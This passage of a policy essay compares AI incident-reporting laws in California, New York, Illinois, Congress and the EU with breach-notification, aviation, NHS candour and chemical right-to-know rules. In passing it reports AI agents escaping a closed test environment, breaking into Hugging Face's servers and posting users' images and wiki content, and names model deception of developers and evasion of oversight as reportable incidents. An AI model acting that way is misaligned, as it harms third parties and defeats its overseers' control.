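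SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The second is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that the model runs on) that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means the risk of a single incident that exceeds the threshold Booth described (50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) and involves certain kinds of conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

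The casualty threshold is only part of the definition, because one injury is enough if a model escapes control. But the injury has to be bodily, so even a serious break-in at another company's servers would not count as a loss of control under SB 53. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation.

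When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is much shorter, and the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. This rule wouldn't have applied at Tumbler Ridge, because a user describing violence to a chatbot is not a critical safety incident under any of the four headings. It only superficially resembles the duty that British Columbia's premier wanted afterwards.

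New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version borrows California's definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. The second condition is useful because a company that already has the facts can't postpone the deadline by declining to draw the conclusion. But it leaves open whether a developer has learned facts that only one team knows, which was the difficulty with OpenAI's sightings in late May.

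New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report and uses a similar "reasonable belief" test, but requires them to notify both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The governor signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Daily Herald, a newspaper in suburban Chicago, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Their support suggests that large developers can accept confidential reporting, which could mean either that the approach works or that it requires little of them.

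All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so journalists and victims have no right to see them. The public will instead get a yearly summary, anonymised and aggregated. California's office must start producing these from January 2027, New York's from January 2028, and Illinois's agency by January 2029. The summaries go to legislators and the governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because few companies train models of this size, a summary covering only one or two incidents may have to omit almost everything except their number to conceal the developer.

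The public could learn a little more under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 2028, the Act requires each large frontier developer to pay for a yearly independent audit and publish a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Readers may therefore learn that a company's incident process works badly, but not what happened to anyone as a result.

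The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under all three laws, only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to report, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these laws set no fine if they fail to.

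### Two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. In September, the bill was still with the House committees that received it on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

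The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows the state laws closely, but it drops the condition of death or injury from two of the four kinds of incident. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count, as would any unauthorised access to its weights. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but on an ordinary reading the term covers agents that leave a closed test environment and break into another company. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours, and it might have had to report the wiki posts as well.

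Reports would go confidentially to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, and only staff with a specific need to know could see them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. The penalty is also larger than a simple comparison with the state figures suggests, because each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a company that reported thirty days late could owe up to $30 million.

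In return, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill targets. The regulator-first view offers some support for this, because one national office is better placed to compare incidents than several state offices with different deadlines. But if that office neglects its work, the states could not fill the gap with new obligations of their own.

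A second bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, according to the business news site PYMNTS, which summarised a Reuters report. The incidents include attempts by a model to evade human oversight. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress. Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism for policymakers. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to committee on 25 June and lists no amendments.

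Tiered reporting is sensible because it keeps routine reports with specialists and sends grave ones to people with wider powers. As PYMNTS describes Moran's bill, however, every tier is inside the government. A serious enough incident would reach Congress in two days, but no tier includes the organisation whose systems the model entered.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for AI in sensitive uses and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The first, in Article 73, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or biometric identification, and those built into certain regulated products. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. This is the national body that enforces safety rules for products on sale.

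A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of learning about it or, in some cases, of the deployer learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a widespread infringement, meaning a breach that harms people across several member states. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

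This trigger is much wider than the American ones. It could cover a hiring system that unlawfully rejects women, even if nobody is injured, or a single death caused by a model far below the frontier. Neither would be a critical safety incident under the state laws.

It is harder to establish whether Article 73 already binds anyone. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since changed *Article 113* of the Act to delay the sections that define high-risk systems and set the requirements for them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August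 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The text of the delay does not seem to mention Article 73, which is in a different chapter, on monitoring products after their sale. But Article 73 places a duty on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. Few companies, if any, will probably have to file an Article 73 report before December 2027. The Commission put its draft guidance and template out for comment in September 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version.

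Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports. A signatory has 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then updates the office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

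The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so its report was due by 25 July if the five-day category applied. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The wiki posts show how that can happen, since they don't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

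Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
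|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of, or tampering with, weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority within 24 hours | $1 million per violation | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another authority | $1 million, then $3 million | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |
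| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; police or another authority | $1 million, then $3 million | Anonymised yearly summary by January 2029; redacted audits |
| FRONTIER Act (bill only) | As in California, but loss of control and access to weights count without injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Commerce Department; police | $1 million per violation per day | Anonymised yearly summary to Congress by January 2028 |
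| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment from a high-risk system | 15, 10 or 2 days | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state | No required publication of reports |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | 15, 10, 5 or 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the Act itself | No required publication of reports |

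### How far the laws follow aviation

These laws copy aviation's confidentiality but omit much of the protection that aviation gives people who report. NASA collects pilots' reports because it can't punish pilots. Illinois sends a copy of each report directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue a developer under the act. California's attorney general can share reports with other parts of government, and New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general. None of the three state laws guarantees that a report won't be used against the company that files it.

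Aviation may need immunity more than these laws do, because its reporting system is voluntary and these laws compel companies to report. But compulsion works only if staying silent is more expensive than reporting, and a company that fears a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars may prefer to risk a $1 million fine. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty and the EU's fines, set as a percentage of turnover, would make that gamble less attractive.

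A bigger difference is that NASA's confidential system covers near misses and unsafe conditions but not accidents. When an airliner crashes, the operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates and publishes findings that name the airline. Since 1996, US law has also required airlines to have a plan for notifying passengers' families.

The state AI laws nearly reverse this. They keep the most serious incidents confidential, including fatal ones, and mostly exclude near misses. NASA's analysts find patterns because they receive tens of thousands of accounts a year. If most AI incidents hurt nobody, as in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, the state offices will receive very few reports, and the benefit of comparing cases across companies will be small.

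The states do collect some information before anyone is hurt. Large frontier developers must send each state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. OpenAI's agents got out during internal training and testing, so an early warning of that kind of incident might appear in these summaries. But developers write the summaries themselves, and a developer that hasn't noticed its agents posting on a wiki can't report it.

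### No duty to tell the people harmed

None of the six sets of rules requires the developer, or the authority that receives its report, to notify the people an incident has harmed. The omission is easy to miss in the California and New York laws because legislators promised so much in the opening findings. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to alert "policymakers and the public" to serious risks, and called public-facing information sharing a key instrument of transparency. On incidents, though, the public receives only the yearly summary.

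Officials could still warn victims after receiving a confidential report. An exemption from public records law stops outsiders from demanding the report, but it doesn't by itself forbid an agency to warn people about a danger described in it. An emergency office that receives a report of a dangerous model could issue a warning, and police who are told within 24 hours about an imminent threat to someone's life could contact that person. Officials would decide whether to give these warnings, and they may reasonably worry about getting a technical matter wrong or exposing a trade secret.

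New York's law gives its office the clearest opportunity to require wider disclosure. The office can make rules, and under the act it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information after a critical safety incident. It could, but does not have to, use that power to require a public notice and perhaps letters to the people affected, although the act refers only to reporting and publication.

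The EU's rules offer more routes for reaching affected people because they cover deployers as well as developers. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authority. A provider that finds its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act must correct it and inform the deployers. The information then reaches the hospital or employer using the system, which often has the names of the people affected. Market surveillance authorities can also order a company to alert end users at risk, or the public, under the EU's general product safety rules. When an incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission, which may be in touch with the people affected. These routes will matter more once the high-risk rules apply.

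All the American laws leave other legal duties in place, so a company that reports confidentially to California must still send any notices that data breach laws require. A victim can also still sue for injury under ordinary law, and a court might order the company to hand over records that the public can't request. But a person has to suspect an AI system before suing over it. Someone who was refused a job, or whose scan a computer misread, may not suspect one, and the report that would have alerted them is confidential.

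The Hugging Face breach illustrates the drawback of telling only a regulator. Suppose OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents sooner, reported it promptly and fully to an authority, and told nobody else. It would have complied with every rule in the table that applied to it, but Hugging Face would have had to rely on an official to pass on the information.

### An agency that can act

The best reply to this objection is that regulators should be told first and victims can still be told afterwards. Once officials have verified a report, they can decide who else needs to know and make a reluctant company inform those people. To do this, the regulator needs powers, staff and some obligation to use them.

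The three states have given their offices few powers. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send and may forward them to other parts of government, but SB 53 does not authorise it to demand further documents about an incident or to order a fix. The act lets the attorney general seek penalties when a developer fails to report, makes misleading statements or breaks its own safety framework, but it contains no general power to make the developer repair the harm. New York's and Illinois's incident provisions are much the same. These laws therefore mostly lack the advantage with which the argument began, that an authority can compel detail. Attorneys general do have investigative powers under other laws, and California's is reportedly using them to examine the July breach.

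The FRONTIER Act would supply some of the missing powers. According to the sponsors' summary, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, and courts could review the decision. But that power is for disasters on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so it wouldn't help the department make a developer write to forty website owners. EU authorities have broader powers, including access to documentation and the power to order a product's withdrawal.

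Even an authority with the right to demand information may wait a long time for it. Eight months after first questioning OpenAI, British Columbia's privacy commissioner was still in court defending an order for the answers, and the families in Tumbler Ridge had to wait just as long. A confidential channel would not necessarily have shortened the wait, because the commissioner's difficulty was enforcement.

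The offices also need staff with the right expertise. New York and Illinois will charge large frontier developers for the cost of running their schemes, which protects the offices from budget cuts, and New York has placed its office in a department used to supervising banks and insurers. California and Illinois have chosen emergency-management agencies, which know how to respond to a wildfire or a chemical spill but will have to hire or borrow people who can read an agent's logs and tell whether a developer's explanation is plausible. Without such people, an office will know only what the company chose to include in the "short and plain statement" described in the statutes.

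All three states and the FRONTIER Act also let members of the public report a critical safety incident. The authority must review a developer's report but only "may" review one from the public, so an injured person who works out that an AI system was responsible and reports it has no assurance that an official will read the report. This is a poor way to catch a company that has failed to report an incident, since the most likely source of evidence is someone the company harmed.

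A legislature could answer much of the objection while keeping reports confidential. It could require the authority to decide, within a fixed number of days, whether anyone outside government needs a warning or a notice, to record its reasons, and to order the developer or deployer to send any message needed. A named official would then be responsible for a decision not to tell the victims. The legislature could also end a report's confidentiality on a set date unless the authority found a specific reason to extend it. Officials would still hear first, and a company could still report early without its report being made public the next day.

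## The case for telling affected people directly

A company can report an incident to a regulator within 72 hours while the affected patients go on trusting a wrong scan result. Supporters of direct notice want the company or an authority to tell those patients promptly and individually, regardless of what the company reports to officials.

The most practical reason to tell affected people is that they can limit damage only if they know about it. Skinner (2003), in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, quotes Beth Givens, director of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, on identity theft, "the earlier you know, the easier it is for you to stop the damage." Victims at the time usually took 14 months to find out that someone had stolen their identity, and the average victim then spent 175 hours restoring it. Harm from an AI error can grow in the same way,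 as when a missed tumour spreads or several agencies copy a false record.

People also need to know about an incident before they can seek redress. According to Skinner, merchants in the early 2000s rarely volunteered that they had lost customers' data and waited for customers to complain about strange charges. Customers could see those charges on their statements, but many AI errors leave nothing that the victim could notice.

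A third argument is that affected people have a stronger claim to the information than the public does, even when they can't use it. Once the shooting in Tumbler Ridge had happened, the bereaved families could do nothing with the fact that OpenAI's staff had debated calling the police. On this view, the company still wronged them by leaving a newspaper to reveal it. A sceptic may reply that hurt feelings matter less than a fast public warning, but a company can usually avoid that conflict by telephoning the family on the morning it publishes. The claim weakens as the harm gets smaller, and few people would argue that a user who got a rude answer from a chatbot has a right to hear about the fault before everyone else.

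### California's breach law

Data breach notification is the most developed legal version of this idea. In early April 2002 a hacker broke into a California state data centre that held the names, social security numbers and payroll details of all 265,000 state employees. Staff at the centre discovered the intrusion on 7 May, but the state employees were not told until 21 May. A police task force had told the centre not to report the breach during the investigation.

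The law firm Littler points out that the exposed records included those of state legislators. That year the legislature passed SB 1386, the first US state law to require breach notification. From July 2003, any business or state agency holding Californians' computerised personal information had to tell them, "without unreasonable delay", if it reasonably believed that an unauthorised person had acquired it. The police could ask for a delay. Organisations did not have to give notice if the data was encrypted. If they lacked contact details or faced costs above $250,000, they could use a substitute such as a website posting and the news media. Residents harmed by a failure to notify could sue.

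Credit card companies objected that customers didn't need to know, because they would not have to pay for fraudulent charges. Skinner answers that this protection often depended on customers spotting the charges within a reasonable time, so customers who weren't told could lose it. The same reply applies to AI errors, because a right to appeal against a decision is of little use to someone who learns only after the deadline that the software was faulty.

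Every other state eventually followed California, according to Recording Law's *California Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026). California took a long time to fill the gaps in its own law. EPIC's *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011) describes the amendment that first specified what a notice had to contain, including instructions for contacting credit agencies. The state had no fixed deadline until January 2026, when it began requiring notice within 30 days after a business discovers the breach.

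### How the GDPR orders the notices

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to notify the regulator and individuals, with a different threshold for each. It distinguishes the "controller", the organisation that decides how to use personal data, from a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the hospital example, the hospital would be the controller, and a software company that stored its scans would be a processor.

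Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* (2016), requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the national data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. The controller must describe the breach, its likely consequences and what it is doing about them. It can give approximate numbers and supply missing facts in phases, but must explain any delay beyond 72 hours.

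Article 34, the text of which appears in GDPR.eu's *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, covers the individuals. If the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them, the controller must tell them without undue delay, in clear and plain language. There are three exceptions:

- The controller had already made the data unreadable to outsiders, for example by encrypting it.
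- The controller has since acted to ensure that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise.
- Contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, in which case the controller must instead inform them just as effectively through a public communication.

Unlike the American AI laws, EU law on data breaches provides for a regulator that hears first and can order the company to tell the victims if it has not already done so.

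The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the data protection authorities' joint body, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that reporting to the authority early helps a company decide correctly whether to notify individuals, but does not excuse a failure to notify them. If people face an immediate threat of identity theft, the company may exceptionally have to tell them before it tells the authority. The message to individuals has to be separate from newsletters and routine updates, and a press release or corporate blog post is not enough by itself.

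The EDPB argues that the higher threshold for notifying individuals protects them from "notification fatigue". Whether people read and act on these notices is a separate, empirical question. A company that fails to notify either the authority or the individuals can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover.

An EU proposal described by Clifford Chance (2026) would require companies to report only high-risk breaches to authorities, within 96 hours instead of 72. The EU's data protection bodies support this part of the proposal. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The higher threshold would spare authorities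 many trivial reports. But a company that wrongly rated a breach as low-risk would not have to tell the authority or the victims, and an authority unaware of the breach could hardly order the company to notify them.

### Incidents without a data breach

These laws do not cover most of the harms on the OECD's list. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The EDPB stresses that every such breach is a security incident. California's law was narrower still as passed, covering only breaches of a person's name together with a social security number, a driving licence or identity card number, or an account number with its access code.

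Suppose an attack on a hospital's computers blocks access to patients' scans for a day. The EDPB gives a similar case as an example of a breach that could put patients at risk, since the hospital might have to cancel operations. The hospital would probably have to tell the data protection authority, and also the patients if the risk was high. If its software instead misread every scan for a month while the files stayed safe and available, neither Article 33 nor Article 34 of the GDPR would require it to tell anyone.

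Some AI incidents involve a breach. OpenAI's agents posted users' images to image-hosting sites, and where those images showed identifiable people in the EU, Article 34 of the GDPR might well apply. The Hugging Face break-in could also have triggered it if the agents had read customers' personal data. But Article 34 would not have covered the man arrested on a false facial recognition match or the families in Tumbler Ridge.

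A legislature could keep the GDPR's sequence and change the trigger to serious harm, or an error likely to cause it. This would be hard to apply because a data breach is usually a distinct event, while an AI system that works as its developer intended may still be wrong about one person in twenty. If every wrong decision counted as an incident, a bank would be sending notices every day. Counting only unusual failures would mean not telling people harmed by ordinary errors, who may be just as badly off.

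### Families before the press

The clearest rule about who should be told first comes from American aviation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on the bill, *Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act of 1996* (1996), describes what relatives had gone through. Pan Am left a message on one family's answering machine saying that their daughter had been on flight 103, that the plane had gone down over Scotland with no survivors, and that they could call with any questions. Another family called the hotline but didn't learn until the next morning that their son had been on board. The person who called them offered to report back every 15 minutes but never called again.

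After a crash near Pittsburgh, some families complained that 38 caskets of unidentified remains had been buried without their knowledge. The burial took place the day before a memorial service at which the families saw only two caskets. An airline spokesman said the company had not told relatives unless they asked, because it thought knowing would distress them too much. Some of the families called this unnecessary and deceitful. They could not have used the information to protect themselves or to win a larger settlement, so their complaint rests on the moral argument alone.

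Under the act, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must ensure, as far as practicable, that families are briefed on the accident, its causes and any other findings before any public briefing. It must also tell families individually about its hearings, and the committee noted that a general announcement would not be enough. Each airline must have a plan for notifying a passenger's family before it publishes the passenger's name, in person if practicable. Gail Dunham's group of air crash families campaigned for the act. *Benefits and History of the Federal Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act* (Dunham, 2009) lists briefing families before the press among the act's benefits.

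Congress has since extended the act. It first covered only crashes with a major loss of life, because the complaints had been about those crashes. The current text, in OpenJurist's *Assistance to families of passengers involved in aircraft accidents*, applies to any loss of life in an airline accident for which the NTSB leads the investigation. Since 2018 the board has also been able to treat people injured or killed on the ground as "passengers", with the same claim to a briefing. They are the aviation equivalent of third parties affected by an AI incident.

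A developer could follow the same order whenever it knows who the victims are. OpenAI knew by February that the Tumbler Ridge killer was a user whose account it had closed. Under a rule like aviation's, someone would have had to brief the families about the ban and the staff debate before the company explained either in public. The rule could not have stopped a leak to a newspaper, but a prompt briefing would have left less time for one. Identifying the people affected is easier for airlines because they have a passenger list, and many AI incidents have no equivalent.

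### Candour in English health care

The statutory duty of candour in English health care, though not written for AI, fits AI errors better than breach law does. It followed a public inquiry into neglect at Stafford Hospital, and has applied to hospitals run by the National Health Service (NHS) since 2014 and to other providers since 2015. When something unintended or unexpected in a patient's care appears to have caused death or significant harm, or could do so, the provider must tell the patient or the family in person as soon as reasonably practicable. It must give a true account of the facts known so far, explain what further enquiries it will make, apologise, and follow up in writing. Failing to notify is a criminal offence.

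If scan-reading software missed a tumour and the patient's treatment suffered, an English hospital would have to tell the patient once it became aware of the incident, just as it would if a radiologist had missed the tumour. The developer has no equivalent duty to the patient. If the developer knows about the fault and the hospital doesn't, whether the patient is told depends on the developer warning the hospital.

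The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, now in Parliament, would place a duty of candour on public officials more widely. It is nicknamed the "Hillsborough Law" after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died. Police leaders spread false accounts of the disaster and withheld evidence, and the families fought for decades to correct those accounts (New Law Journal, *Hillsborough Law imposes duty of candour*, 2026). The government introduced the bill in September 2025 and delayed it in January amid concern over an amendment about the security services (Public Law Project, 2026). The House of Commons passed it on 14 July 2026, but it still needed the approval of the House of Lords.

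The bill's main duty is to be frank with inquiries, investigations and inquests. The law firm Capsticks notes that the bill covers government departments and NHS organisations, and puts a statutory duty of candour with criminal sanctions on individuals for the first time. Families would benefit because officials could no longer lawfully mislead an inquest, but the inquest may be years after the event. The existing health care duty is much quicker for patients, because the hospital must speak to them directly without waiting for an investigation to open.

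### Colorado's notices

Among American AI laws, Colorado's comes closest to requiring direct notice to affected people. On 14 May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with SB 26-189, which covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A deployer, such as an employer or a lender, must tell people before it uses such a tool on them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must give them a plain-language explanation within 30 days, Particle News reports. They can then ask to correct errors in their personal data and to have a person review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

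Colorado's law, like California's rules on automated decisions, requires a conspicuous notice at the outset (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The rights it gives people after an adverse outcome matter more here, because a refusal is enough to trigger them. The deployer doesn't have to discover a fault, decide whether it amounts to an incident or admit anything, and it already has the applicant's address. Someone turned down for a loan because the software used another person's debts can spot a mistake that the lender might never notice.

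Colorado's notice is less useful when the fault is in the system rather than in one person's data. An applicant can't tell from a single explanation that the software has been marking down everyone over fifty. The lender might discover this months later, but the law firms' summaries of the act describe no duty to write again to the people it had refused. Adding this duty would be a modest change, since deployers must keep compliance records for three years. The act also does nothing for people harmed outside such decisions, including the victims of a cloned voice or an escaped AI agent.

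Only the attorney general can enforce the act, as Lowenstein Sandler explains, so an applicant who never receives an explanation can't sue under it but could still bring a claim under the state's discrimination law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

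### When the early facts are wrong

Airlines used to resist telling families anything until they had checked the whole passenger list. They could print a list at once, but it might contain misspelled names, people who had missed a connection or passengers travelling on someone else's ticket, and they feared that wrong information would be worse than none. That worry is serious because an airline that tells the wrong family of a death does them terrible harm, as does a hospital that wrongly tells a patient it missed a cancer.

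Some families wanted the passenger list immediately, even if it was inaccurate, but Congress compromised. An airline must notify each family once it has verified that their relative was aboard, without waiting to verify the other passengers, and must give the NTSB its unverified list on request. The committee's bill also protected airlines from damages over honest mistakes in preparing the list. The GDPR allows for uncertainty in reports to authorities, and the EDPB says there is no penalty for reporting a breach that turns out not to have happened. English hospitals only have to state the facts they know on the day they give notice.

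Uncertainty about the cause of an incident need not delay a notice to affected people, just as it need not delay a warning. Uncertainty about who was affected is harder to deal with. A sensible test is what the recipient would do in response to a mistaken notice. A hospital can ask five hundred patients to come back for a second scan on fairly weak evidence, since a needless scan takes an afternoon and causes some anxiety. It should be much surer before telling any of them that the software missed a tumour, because that patient may agree to unnecessary surgery.

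### Notices that protect the sender

When a company notifies people it has harmed, they may sue it. A company that kept no records can truthfully tell them it has no evidence of misuse. The director of the California data centre reportedly said there was no evidence that the hacker had downloaded, printed or accessed the employees' information, but he also told a state senate subcommittee that he doubted anyone would ever be completely sure the data was safe. Skinner thinks it more likely that the centre had no information either way.

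The usual remedy is to prescribe what a notice must contain, as California did in 2011 and as Article 34 does. This prevents a company from leaving out the likely consequences, but the company can still describe them as unlikely. For AI incidents, legislators could also require the notice to say what the company checked, what it could not check and which dates its logs cover. Readers could then tell whether the company had looked for a problem and found none, or had been unable to look.

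Aviation relies less on the airline's own account. The NTSB briefs families on the causes, and an independent charity coordinates their emotional support. For 45 days after a crash, lawyers and potential parties to a lawsuit may not make unsolicited contact with the injured or the relatives about a claim. The ban covers settlement offers from the airline as well as approaches from lawyers, some of whom handed out business cards in a hotel where relatives were staying after the ValuJet crash in Florida. An AI rule could similarly bar a developer from attaching a waiver or a settlement offer to its notice.

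No AI authority has an investigative staff on the scale of the NTSB's, so most notices would still come from the company. But a regulator that already has the company's confidential report could check the notice against it before it goes out, provided the check had a deadline of a day or two. If the company reported to the regulator that the software had misread 4,000 scans but wrote "a small number" in its letter to patients, an official could send the letter back.

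## The case for telling the public: chemical right-to-know laws and the press

Notifying people directly requires knowing who was affected, and nobody has a list of everyone who has lost money to a cloned voice. Supporters of public disclosure would put the facts of each incident in a searchable public record, so that people could check whether it concerned them without waiting for a company to identify them. Journalists could also search the record and inform readers who didn't know to look. The record would last, so someone who fell ill years after a missed diagnosis could still look up the fault.

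American law has treated hazardous chemicals in roughly this way since 1986.

### Bhopal and Institute

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed at least 3,700 people and injured more than 500,000, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guide to the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act* (2025). Union Carbide made the same gas, methyl isocyanate, at a sister plant in Institute, West Virginia. An internal company memo had warned of a "runaway reaction" that could make storage tanks fail catastrophically. The Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils* dates the memo to 11 September 1984, almost three months before Bhopal. A congressman, Henry Waxman, made it public in January 1985.

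The Institute plant had its own leak on Sunday 11 August 1985, which Coppock reconstructs in *Communicating Corporate Disaster*. The gas escaped at 9:24, and the plant's alarm sounded within a minute. At 9:35 the county's emergency office heard of the leak, but not what had leaked, because nobody at the plant knew yet. The shift supervisor ran a computer simulation using methyl isocyanate as a stand-in, and it predicted that the cloud would stay inside the plant's boundaries. The plant's first message to the county therefore did not indicate that anyone needed to leave.

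The cloud drifted into a residential area and across the river to a shopping centre. The county siren sounded at about ten o'clock, but a later canvass of residents showed that the sirens had not warned most of them. Hospitals treated 134 people and admitted 28.

Workers and communities in several states were already demanding information about hazardous materials when the two leaks strengthened their case, according to the EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986.

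### Committees, telephone calls and inventories

The U.S. Code's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know* (2017) requires each governor to appoint a state emergency response commission, which appoints a local committee in every district to plan for chemical leaks. Each local committee must include people from the broadcast and print media, along with elected officials, police, firefighters, health and hospital staff, community groups, and the owners of hazardous plants.

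A plant that holds more than a set weight of an "extremely hazardous substance" has 60 days to tell the commission and the committee, and must name an employee to work with them. The committee then writes an emergency plan that lists the plants, the hospitals and other places at extra risk, and the evacuation routes. The plan also explains how officials will work out who is in the path of a release and warn the public. It therefore settles much of the question of whom to tell before anything leaks.

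When a plant releases more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, it must immediately contact the state commission and the coordinator for every local committee whose area the release is likely to affect. The quantities range from 1 to 5,000 pounds in 24 hours. The caller gives whatever is known about the chemical's name, the amount, the health risks and any precautions, such as evacuation. Releases that expose only people on the site are exempt. As soon as practicable, the plant must follow up in writing with what it did to contain the release and what medical attention exposed people may need. The U.S. Code's *Public availability of plans, data sheets, forms, and followup notices* gives the public access to this follow-up.

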